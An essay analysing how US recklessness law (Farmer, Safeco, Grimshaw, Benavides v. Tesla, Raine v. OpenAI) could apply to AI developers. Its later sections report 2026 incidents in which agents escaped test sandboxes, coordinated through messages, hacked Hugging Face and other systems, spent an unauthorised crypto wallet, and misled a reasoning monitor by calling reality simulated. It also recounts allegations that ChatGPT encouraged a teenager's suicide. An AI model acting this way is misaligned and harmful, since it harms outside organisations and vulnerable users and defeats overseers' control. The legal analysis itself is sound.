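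Courts do not apply either definition uniformly. In *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, Rapp describes recklessness as one of the oldest and most poorly understood ideas in tort law and argues that judges have never interpreted its main elements consistently. Rapp's own summary of the Restatement refers to "conscious disregard", although section 500 also covers people who did not know the relevant facts but had reason to. Massachusetts also requires that the conduct made serious injury or death highly likely.

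### Why the civil and criminal answers can differ

The US Supreme Court compared the two meanings in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994). Dee Farmer, a transgender woman in a federal men's prison, alleged that another prisoner had beaten and raped her after officials placed her in the general population. To succeed under the Eighth Amendment, which prohibits cruel and unusual punishment, she had to prove that the officials were deliberately indifferent to her safety. Justice David Souter treated deliberate indifference as a form of recklessness. He explained that civil law generally calls people reckless if they act despite an unjustifiably high risk that they know of or that is so obvious they should know of it, while criminal law generally requires that they be aware of the risk.

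The Court chose the criminal meaning even though Farmer's suit was civil, reasoning that officials who do not know of a danger cannot be inflicting it as a punishment. The wider definition therefore does not always apply to a claim for damages. A jury may still infer that officials knew of a risk from the fact that it was obvious. For an injunction, the Court looked at what officials know while the case is under way, and by then the evidence in court may have made ignorance implausible. If a judge applied the same approach to a developer, the developer could count as aware of a risk it learned about through the lawsuit, even if it did not know of the risk at release.

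In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Court used the civil meaning of recklessness. Federal law requires an insurer to notify a customer if a credit report leads it to charge more. If the insurer "willfully" fails to do so, the customer can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss. Safeco had sent no notices to new customers because it thought the rule applied only to increases in an existing premium. The Court held that "willfully" includes recklessly. It found that Safeco had misread the law, but not recklessly, because the wording could be read Safeco's way and no appeals court or agency had yet given guidance against that reading.

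Under *Safeco*, a company can therefore be wrong about a risk without being reckless, provided its view was reasonable. That standard would help a developer accused of ignoring a disputed forecast more than one whose own tests had measured the danger. In a 2023 case about fraud on the government, the Court clarified that *Safeco* does not protect every company whose lawyers can later construct a reasonable excuse, because what the company believed at the time can also matter.

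In the hospital version of the invented example, a criminal case and a tort case could end differently. A prosecutor may fail to prove that anyone senior was aware of the danger to life. A jury in a tort case could still find that anyone who knew of 1,000 break-ins a day would have seen that hospitals would be among the victims.

### Gross negligence

Gross negligence is a more serious failure of care than ordinary negligence, but states disagree about whether it amounts to recklessness. California defines gross negligence as a lack of even slight care, or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do. The defendant need not have noticed the risk. A developer that released an agent without any testing could be grossly negligent there, even if it believed the agent was harmless.

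Other states have merged gross negligence with recklessness. The Oregon Supreme Court (1973) noted that it had already equated gross negligence with reckless disregard under section 500, and cited a statute that defined gross negligence by "conscious indifference to or reckless disregard of the rights of others". Florida uses similar language for punitive damages. A verdict of gross negligence against a company can therefore mean extreme carelessness in one state and recklessness in another.

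### What a finding of recklessness changes

Plaintiffs rarely need to prove recklessness to win compensation, but it occasionally decides whether they have a claim. In *Rafferty v. Merck* (2018), a man who had taken another company's generic version of a Merck drug sued Merck over its warning label, which the law required the generic manufacturer to copy. The highest court of Massachusetts held that Merck would not be liable to him for negligence but could be for recklessly leaving out a warning of death or grave injury. A judge might make a similar distinction if a developer published a model's weights and another company sold a product built on them. The comparison is loose, though, because the law would not require that company to copy the developer's safeguards.

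The best-known consequence of recklessness is punitive damages. Many states require clear and convincing evidence for them, a standard between the usual civil one and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Constitution also limits the amount. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties exist for similar misconduct. Few awards of ten or more times the compensation will survive. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not use one plaintiff's case to punish a company for injuring other people. A business that sues over one of a thousand break-ins therefore cannot collect punitive damages for the other 999, although the jury may consider the danger to other people in judging how bad the conduct was.

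A developer may also lose its insurance cover. In California, insurers do not cover a loss that the policyholder causes wilfully. Recklessness alone does not normally count as wilful, but acting while knowing that damage is highly probable or substantially certain can. If a developer had calculated 1,000 break-ins a day, its insurer would have a strong argument for refusing to pay. California and Florida also forbid insurers to cover punitive damages for a company's own misconduct, though some other states allow it.

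Contractual waivers protect a developer less as its fault becomes more serious. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a 14-year-old girl with developmental disabilities drowned at a city summer camp after her mother signed a form releasing the city from claims of negligence. The California Supreme Court held that such a form generally cannot release an organisation from liability for future gross negligence. The same rule would apply to an AI company that relies on its terms of service. Those terms also cannot bind anyone who has not agreed to them, such as a business whose computers an AI agent enters on somebody else's instructions.

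Recklessness now matters less when the plaintiff was also at fault. Under older law, careless plaintiffs could not recover from a negligent defendant but could recover in full from a reckless one. Most states now divide responsibility by percentage, usually even when the defendant was reckless. But recklessness still matters in New York, where a defendant who is no more than half to blame normally pays only his own share of losses such as pain and suffering. He loses that protection if he showed reckless disregard for other people's safety. This could matter if a hacker with no money misuses a model, because the victim could then collect the hacker's share of those losses from a reckless developer.

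### Conscious disregard in California

Section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows punitive damages for "oppression, fraud, or malice". Malice covers conduct intended to injure and despicable conduct carried on with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety. The plaintiff must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Courts take conscious disregard to mean that the defendant was aware of the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them. California's test is therefore closer to the Model Penal Code than to the Restatements, and an obvious risk that nobody at the company noticed does not meet it.

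*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981) concerned the Pinto, the model at issue in Indiana's failed prosecution. Richard Grimshaw was 13 when the Pinto he was riding in stalled on a motorway and another car hit it from behind, burning him severely. His lawyers showed that Ford's crash tests had revealed that the fuel tank was weak and that managers had gone ahead with production. Improvements costing about $15 a car would have made the tank much safer. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million. The appeal court upheld the lower figure and rejected Ford's argument that malice required an intention to injure. The legislature later made punitive damages harder to win by adding the word "despicable" and the higher standard of proof.

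Under section 3294, a company also owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent acted with the required state of mind, authorised or ratified the wrongdoing, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees with substantial discretion over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy. It held that a manager who ran eight shops and at least 65 employees was a managing agent. A chief executive who overrules his safety team is plainly senior enough. If an engineer quietly disables a filter, the company probably doesn't owe punitive damages unless someone senior learns of it and approves.

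A rule that depends on awareness can discourage companies from investigating risks. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the threat of liability gives developers a reason not to look for or disclose new risks, which is especially worrying because society relies on them to discover those risks. Punitive damages may make this worse, since a test report that reaches the chief executive is the evidence a plaintiff needs. The Restatements weaken the incentive to stay ignorant of obvious risks, because ignorance of those is no excuse, but they do little about dangers that only a difficult and expensive test would reveal.

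### Benavides v. Tesla

The largest recent award for recklessness involving an automated system came from a car crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it while pressing the accelerator. Pressing the accelerator overrode part of the system. The car passed a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

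McGee settled with the plaintiffs, who then sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it did not stop drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, use a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, or brake for hazards outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

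In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was

$129 million × 0.33 = $42.57 million.

Tesla owed the estate $19.5 million and Angulo $23.1 million in compensatory damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury also awarded them $200 million in punitive damages to share, which brought the total Tesla owed to about $243 million.

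The jury could add that sum only if it found clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) explains. Intentional misconduct required that Tesla knew its conduct was wrong and very likely to cause injury, and continued anyway. Gross negligence required conduct "so reckless or wanting in care" that it amounted to conscious disregard or indifference to people's lives, safety or rights. The award therefore establishes at least recklessness in this sense, but not that Tesla wanted a crash or expected this one.

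Tesla replied that McGee alone was to blame and that the company had shown no "reckless disregard for human life". Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the case as pending there.

The appeal could decide how close Florida's civil standard comes to its criminal one. The Chamber relies on a 1986 Florida Supreme Court ruling that punitive damages against a manufacturer require a reckless disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter". It also argues that a company should rarely pay punitive damages if it meets every industry standard, as the Chamber says Tesla did. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver mainly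 responsible. The driver's fault is a good reason to reduce Tesla's share of the compensation, as the jury did, but a company can still be reckless about how it expects careless people to use its product.

Tesla's supporters have a stronger point in *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), which concerned another fatal Autopilot crash. The dead driver's estate argued that Tesla had put money and market share ahead of safety, and Tesla answered that the driver was a software engineer who understood technology (Florida District Court of Appeal, 2025). The appeals court refused to let the estate seek punitive damages, because Autopilot was state of the art, complied with industry and regulatory standards, and came with repeated warnings against misuse. A federal court applying Florida law normally has to follow such a ruling. *Benavides* may be distinguishable because Banner was the driver and had the warnings,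 whereas Benavides and Angulo were bystanders. The *Benavides* jury also had more evidence. According to Electrek, it saw internal evidence and could consider how Tesla had marketed Autopilot.

The Chamber also disputes how Judge Bloom calculated the limit on punitive damages. Florida generally limits them to three times the compensation. The judge tripled the full $129 million, which gives a limit of $387 million. The Chamber would triple only Tesla's share, which gives a limit of $127.7 million and would cut the award by more than $72 million. It points out that, under the judge's approach, a company only 1% to blame for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could owe $3 million in punitive damages.

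Attorney General Uthmeier's office, which accuses OpenAI's chief executive of reckless conduct, has filed in the appeal too. Electrek reports that the office's arguments overlap with those behind a failed Florida bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. If the Eleventh Circuit accepts a rule that compliance with industry standards is enough to avoid punitive damages, AI developers could also use it. The rule would help them most where the industry's standards are lax, since a company could then be as careless as its rivals without risking such damages.

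### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. They allege that the chatbot, then running on the GPT-4o model, encouraged his dependence on it, discussed methods of suicide and discouraged him from letting his family see that he needed help.

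Recklessness matters in the case for punitive damages, which the parents seek for the harm Adam suffered before he died. They could win compensation without proving that anyone at OpenAI knew of the danger, because they rely on strict liability for a defective product, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death. The original *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* accuses the company of "conscious disregard for the safety of minor users like Adam", using the language of section 3294. It alleges that Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o, overruled the safety team's objections and cut months of testing. If true, this would also satisfy the managing-agent requirement, since Altman is an officer.

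In their *First Amended Complaint* of October 2025, the parents added the allegation that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards twice. ChatGPT had previously refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, they allege, the company told it instead to give users space to feel heard and never to end the conversation, though also not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content and told the model to take extra care. A later passage of the complaint, however, dates the end of the refusal rule to February 2025.

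The amended complaint still alleges conscious disregard, in the same words and under the same section as before, although a *News Alert* (2025) said the amendment changed the theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". TIME (2025) reported the same change, attributed it to the family's lawyers, and noted that it could increase the damages. But TIME also reported that the lawyers must prove OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them, which describes recklessness. The parents now allege that OpenAI removed the safeguards on purpose, but not that it wanted Adam or anyone else to die.

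The new allegations still matter, because a deliberate change is better evidence of awareness of the risk than a rushed launch. A company that removes a rule about suicide must have known why the rule was there. ChatGPT's earlier refusals also suggest that the precaution was feasible, and the parents add that it continued to block requests that infringed copyright. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that no safeguard ended the conversations. If a jury accepts these allegations, it could find that OpenAI chose not to use a precaution that imposed little burden.

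OpenAI might answer that flat refusals can leave a distressed person feeling rejected, and that making the chatbot more responsive was a reasonable attempt to help. That would be a real defence to conscious disregard if the company's records supported it. In its formal answer of November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility, attributed the harm to misuse of ChatGPT, and pointed out that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. A jury could take those messages as evidence of care, but also as evidence that the system had detected the danger, which is not the same as an officer knowing about it.

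No jury has yet chosen between these accounts. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate 12 wrongful death cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported. *Raine* is now part of that group. The San Francisco Superior Court is handling pretrial proceedings, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*.

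*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen cases by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Swift expected the litigation to last for years. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

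## What a developer must know about the risk

Premise 1, that the developer knows its system can cause serious harm, could mean three different things. A developer may know that AI in general could end in catastrophe. It may know that a particular model has a dangerous tendency, such as breaking into computers when it gets stuck. Or it may know that releasing this model, with the safeguards customers will actually get, is likely to cause a certain kind of harm.

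The developer in the invented example knows the last of these, because it counted 5 break-ins in 10,000 runs with its best filter on. Most of the public evidence about real developers concerns AI in general or the tendencies of particular models. How much that matters depends on how specifically a developer must have foreseen the danger.

### A known danger with an unforeseen trigger

On 21 November 1976, an explosion in a New York chewing-gum factory killed six workers and injured more than 50. The manufacturer, Warner-Lambert, dusted its gum with a powder to stop it sticking to the machines. The powder is normally harmless, but enough of it in the air can explode. The company's insurer had inspected the factory that February, warned of the hazard and recommended an exhaust system. Managers considered several remedies and decided to convert the machines to run without the powder. By November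 they had converted one machine, and the factory was still using about 500 pounds of powder a day.

In *People v. Warner-Lambert Co* (1980), New York's highest court dismissed all charges against a company and four of its managers and officers over a fatal dust explosion. A grand jury had charged them with manslaughter, which required recklessness, and with criminally negligent homicide. The court accepted that the defendants knew of a "broad, undifferentiated risk of explosion" and assumed that this risk was substantial and unjustifiable. But nobody could establish what had ignited the dust. One theory was a spark from a machine breaking up. Another was that liquid nitrogen, which cooled the machines, had condensed oxygen out of the air. The court found no adequate evidence that the defendants foresaw, or should have foreseen, the physical cause of the explosion.

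The prosecutor argued that the defendants would have been guilty whatever set off the dust, even lightning or an intruder's match. The court answered that this would make them guarantors of safety and would bring the looser causation rules of tort into criminal law. It compared the case to an earlier one in which robbers left a drunk man without shoes or glasses beside an unlit road in freezing weather, and a passing driver killed him. The robbers could foresee such a death, but not one caused by an aeroplane making an emergency landing on him.

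The *Warner-Lambert* decision is hard to reconcile with *Welansky*, the nightclub case, in which the cause of the fire did not matter to the Massachusetts court. It can also be criticized because sparks are not unusual in a room full of machinery. But it remains a serious obstacle for a prosecutor in New York. A developer whose executives believe only that AI might someday be catastrophic knows less about the risk than Warner-Lambert's managers, who knew which substance could explode and in which room. The developer in the invented example is much better informed, because it knows that the break-ins need no unusual trigger and how often they happen in ordinary runs.

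*Warner-Lambert* concerned offences that require a death, so the prosecutor had to link the foreseen danger to the way the victims died. Reckless endangerment requires only the danger, so that charge might have avoided the need to prove this link. In tort, a plaintiff can usually succeed if the type of harm was foreseeable, even if the precise sequence of events was unforeseeable.

### Estimates of catastrophe and securities filings

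The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs opens with executives' public statements. In February 2015, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk has compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". The plaintiffs also cite a Google DeepMind paper for the claims that AI that matches people at most mental tasks could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could do irreversible harm to humanity.

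After such statements, a company would struggle to claim that its leaders had never considered catastrophe. But the statements prove little about any one release. Altman wrote his months before he helped to found OpenAI. Amodei's figure covers the whole future of AI, including what other companies and governments do with it, and "really badly" does not specify a kind of harm.

A rough calculation shows how far such an estimate is from a statement about one model. Suppose an executive believes in a 25% chance of disaster, expects the industry to release 200 frontier models before the danger passes, and spreads the risk evenly over them. The risk r from each release then satisfies

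(1 − r)^200 = 0.75,

which makes r about 0.14%, or 1 in 700. For a catastrophe, a jury could well call that substantial. But the even spread is doing most of the work. An executive might think that nearly all the danger lies in models nobody has built yet, and could then hold the 25% estimate while sincerely believing that today's release is safe.

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, which lists the main risks to investors. According to the complaint, Anthropic's amended S-1 of 10 November 2026 warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Companies word securities filings far more carefully than they speak in interviews, so Anthropic cannot dismiss the warning as a loose remark. It is good evidence that senior people had considered how large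 the harm might be.

A risk factor in a securities filing is weak evidence of how likely the company thought the harm was. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out a material risk, so lawyers include remote ones, and a risk factor typically describes what "could" happen. The same law pushes companies to be more specific once something has gone wrong. In a 2021 case about a privacy flaw at Google, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already materialised. A filing that describes an actual break-in by the company's own model would be much better evidence for premise 1 than a paragraph about possible catastrophe.

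### The incidents of 2026

By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged that their agents had entered outside computer systems without permission. The best documented case involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

In May, OpenAI agents in training began leaving messages for one another, which nobody had intended. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to block access. An internal team noticed some of this around that time. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI found that agents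 had taken control of an internal software service. It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

The agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test, ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its involvement on 21 July.

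OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It quarantined the model mainly responsible, an internal prototype it had never planned to release, and delayed its most advanced training runs. It also conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently reviewed the agents' behaviour. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore leaves out May and June, the months that matter most for establishing who knew about the danger beforehand.

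OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during exercises in which Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. One model extracted several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), the two organisations Anthropic had managed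 to reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. It later withdrew that view and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that they had been reckless, meaning willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. "Reckless" here describes the software and is not a legal finding about the company. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. It has given METR broad access for an independent investigation.

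Both companies' worst cases happened while they were testing what their models could do with the usual safeguards switched off, not while a customer was using a released product. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Some of OpenAI's other incidents are evidence against extending that reassurance to all agents. *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on agents doing routine data gathering. Between 25 May and 21 June, they tried to get around blocks at a university library in New Mexico, a public database of American statistics and two Australian government bodies. They obtained some non-public files from one of the Australian bodies, the Medicare statistics service, though apparently no patient records. Australia complained that OpenAI had taken about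 three months to notify it.

US government websites were also affected, including those of the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Education Department (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had listed 19 incidents by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, on 26 June, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September.

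If a company does not discover a June incident until September, the incident can be evidence of conscious disregard only in what the company did from September onwards, not in a launch in July.

Even if a later incident of the same kind killed somebody, *Warner-Lambert* would complicate a criminal case. Anthropic could point out that neither it nor its testing partner knew the internet connection was open. OpenAI's agents got out in July through a previously unknown software flaw, so OpenAI could also argue that it had not foreseen the trigger. That argument is weaker than Warner-Lambert's, because agents had already escaped through the same internal service in May, and by 5 July the security staff knew that agents had taken control of the service. If a court required foresight of each particular flaw, it would excuse almost any developer, because developers normally fix the flaws they foresee.

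### What tests and staff warnings can prove

A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and the results of its safety tests, is often the best evidence that the developer knew the model had a dangerous tendency. Anthropic acknowledged that it had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier system cards. Claude Fable 5 had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer for users' login details.

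Those results put Anthropic on notice that its models sometimes did forbidden things to finish a task, but they did not show that a model would spend hours attacking a real company. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misbehaviour that severe, partly because nobody had tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and looked real in some respects but simulated in others. A plaintiff might argue that this was the same danger on a larger scale, and Anthropic itself does not regard it as a new kind of fault. The company can answer that the change in scale turns a minor risk into a substantial one.

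Anthropic now has more specific knowledge of the risk. It built a simulation of the incident with the harmful software package, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%, but only after they had stated that the environment was simulated, which it was. The figures may therefore not carry over to real systems. Still, a company that has published a rate of 30% cannot call the tendency speculative.

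A developer can know how a model tends to behave without knowing the risk of releasing it. Anthropic tested its safeguards against the three incidents it had studied most closely. The filters that ship with Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the filters in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. A newer monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the worst case because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Estimating the harm from a release requires the rate at which the model misbehaves in customers' hands and the share of misbehavior that gets past every layer of safeguards. Simulated attacks and three past incidents do not supply those numbers. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, who suspects that the tests developers publish have not represented how they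 use the models themselves.

A warning from staff can help show what a developer knew, because it can establish that a named person received specific information on a known date. A memo to the chief executive that read "this agent will break into hospitals" would be stronger evidence than any number of interviews about extinction. General unease is much weaker evidence because it lacks that detail. The employees who told Mills that unreleased models were too unsafe may have been right, but a court would want to know which model they meant, what they expected it to do and whom they told.

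Warnings also look clearer after an accident. If engineers raise fifty concerns and one comes true, the jury will see that one. The company should be able to show how many others it received and how it dealt with them, but this will be hard if it kept no records.

An executive's statement can be evidence both for and against recklessness. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, whom the newsletter thezvi quotes, that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they acted against their developers' wishes. This is an admission by the person in charge that he knew of a risk in particular models. But he made it while explaining why OpenAI had paused the training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold, so it shows awareness of the risk but, so far, not disregard of it. If OpenAI later released the models unchanged,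 the remark would help to prove both awareness and disregard.

### When staff each know part of the story

Perhaps no one at OpenAI knew all the relevant facts before July. One team saw agents on the internet in late May. The on-call staff learned in June that agents were leaving messages for one another. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the alert of 5 July did not realise that the message board existed or why it was important. According to the standfirst of Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI saw models escape in late May and let the evaluation run. This combines what one group of staff saw with a decision that others made a month later. Whether a court may do the same is disputed.

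English courts traditionally looked for a "directing mind", someone senior enough for the law to treat their thoughts as the company's. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that the manager of a single supermarket was not senior enough. Under that approach, what OpenAI's research team and on-call staff knew would count only if it reached someone at the top. The Model Penal Code's rule for serious offences and California's rule for punitive damages have a similar effect.

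An American appeals court went much further in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). The bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and the court let the jury combine what different employees knew about the withdrawals and the reporting rules. Otherwise, a company could escape responsibility by dividing its work so finely that no single employee understood it. Other courts have resisted this approach. In a 2010 case about fraud on the government, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let a jury combine pieces of innocent knowledge to find that a company had a guilty state of mind.

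Combining what different employees knew makes more sense for facts than for attitudes. It is fair to say that OpenAI, as an organisation, had the information that its agents had escaped and were communicating. But conscious disregard also requires a decision to go ahead despite the danger, and one cannot piece that decision together from the separate thoughts of people who never spoke to each other. The advice on 27 June not to stop the test comes closest to such a decision, because the staff who gave it knew about the alert and part of the cause. A prosecutor would have to show that they also understood the danger to outsiders and, under the stricter rules, that somebody senior shared or tolerated their view.

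### Wilful blindness

A company may also lack knowledge of a risk because it deliberately avoided learning about it. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car across the Mexican border with marijuana in a secret compartment. He admitted he had seen the compartment but said he didn't know what was in it. The appeals court held that deliberate ignorance of this kind can count as knowledge.

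The Supreme Court set out the test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, so merely failing to investigate is not enough.

A developer would meet the test for wilful blindness if its safety chief suspected that agents were breaking into outside systems and ordered staff not to search the logs. Using a poor search tool or never thinking to look would not be enough. Anthropic's review of 481 million records is strong evidence against wilful blindness.

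Wilful blindness matters less in a case about recklessness than in one about an offence that requires actual knowledge. Someone who believes that a danger is highly probable is already aware of a risk, and going ahead may be reckless whether or not he avoided confirming the danger. A plaintiff alleging recklessness would mainly use wilful blindness as evidence, since an order not to search the logs suggests that the person who gave it feared what they contained.

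### A formal measure of corporate knowledge

Ignorance is harder to excuse when a company can search millions of records in a day. In *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, Perrier (2025) tries to quantify this idea, building on the philosophical claim that notebooks and computers can be part of how a person thinks, and on legal scholars who apply that claim to companies. On this view, a company's knowledge includes what it can quickly and reliably find out with the systems it has.

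Each way of establishing a fact gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + T/τ) × (1 − error).

Here T is the expected time or cost of the search, τ is a reference time chosen to suit the context, and the error combines the chances that the search misses the evidence, distorts it or verifies it incorrectly. The company's score for a fact is the highest score that any available method achieves. The company counts as able to know the fact if its score reaches a threshold, which rises with the stakes.

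Suppose a developer can search its test logs for break-ins in one day, with an error rate of 15%, and the reference time is ten days. The score is 1/(1 + 0.1) × 0.85, or about 0.77. If the same search took 90 days, the score would fall to about 0.09. With a threshold of 0.7, the developer could plead ignorance if the search took 90 days, but not if it took one day.

Perrier then matches these scores to the legal categories. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a reliable check and got the result. It has constructive knowledge, meaning the law treats it as knowing, if it could easily have run such a check but did not. It is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoided a cheap check that was nearly certain to give the answer.

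Perrier defines recklessness as relying on a system despite clear evidence that it is unreliable. Perrier's example is a company that puts a self-driving car on snowy roads after validating the car's vision only in sunshine and seeing high error rates in simulated winter conditions. Negligence is a failure of the organisation as a whole to maintain the means of finding out important facts, and Perrier measures it by the weighted share of those facts that the company can establish. On this account, a firm is negligent if it trains a medical system mainly on one group of patients and never builds checks to show how the system performs on others.

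The distinction is useful because recklessness and negligence require different evidence. Recklessness is proved by a bad test result and a decision to go ahead, while negligence depends on which tests the company was equipped to run. But Perrier also suggests that deploying a high-stakes system with no validation at all may point to recklessness, which makes the distinction less clear. Under the Model Penal Code, however, a failure to test is at most negligent unless the company was aware of the risk in some other way.

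The formula has other weaknesses. Somebody must choose the threshold and the reference time, and those choices determine the outcome of most cases. Perrier's simulation used 62 invented documents and two invented companies, which illustrates the method but does not validate it. Anthropic's first review, a better test, found three incidents in about a day but missed a fourth. Chan described the AI tools that investigators used on the records of the Hugging Face incident as "super, super unreliable".

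A formal measure also raises the question of whether an agent's records count as its developer's knowledge. Forlini reports that the reasoning of the agent with the cryptocurrency wallet included questions about whether it had permission to spend the money and whether doing so was ethical. That reasoning was in OpenAI's logs from June until September. A company is normally treated as knowing what its employees know, but the agent is not an employee. Perrier's approach avoids having to decide whether software can know anything. It measures how easily OpenAI could have found the passage, which depends on how well the company's monitoring worked that summer.

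### Does a knowledge test punish careful developers?

Suppose two developers release identical agents that go on to do the same harm. One developer had tested its agent, measured 5 break-ins in 10,000 runs and published the figure, which gives the plaintiff proof that it knew of the risk. The other ran no tests and can say that it didn't know. Ramakrishnan warned that this would discourage testing.

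The 2026 incidents make this worry concrete. Two of the organisations Claude broke into had not noticed, and might never have found out without Anthropic's review. The fourth incident came to light through records that Anthropic was assembling for an outside investigator. A company that cared less about its reputation for safety could have searched less thoroughly and avoided the lawsuits in which plaintiffs now quote such disclosures.

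A knowledge test penalises a developer for releasing a model despite a known danger, not for discovering the danger. A developer that finds a danger and then removes it, or holds the model back, has not disregarded the risk. This helps less when testing leaves a small risk that no available filter can remove. The careful developer must then either withhold a useful product or release it with a written record of the harm it expects, while a rival that did not test can release the same product without such a record.

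A legal duty to test would remove the rival's advantage, because having no results would violate the law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to report serious incidents. Constantin pointed out that these rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames for the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI used it only internally. A duty that starts at release would miss the stage at which the worst known incidents took place. Passing the required tests also does not prove that a model is safe, as Anthropic's audits showed.

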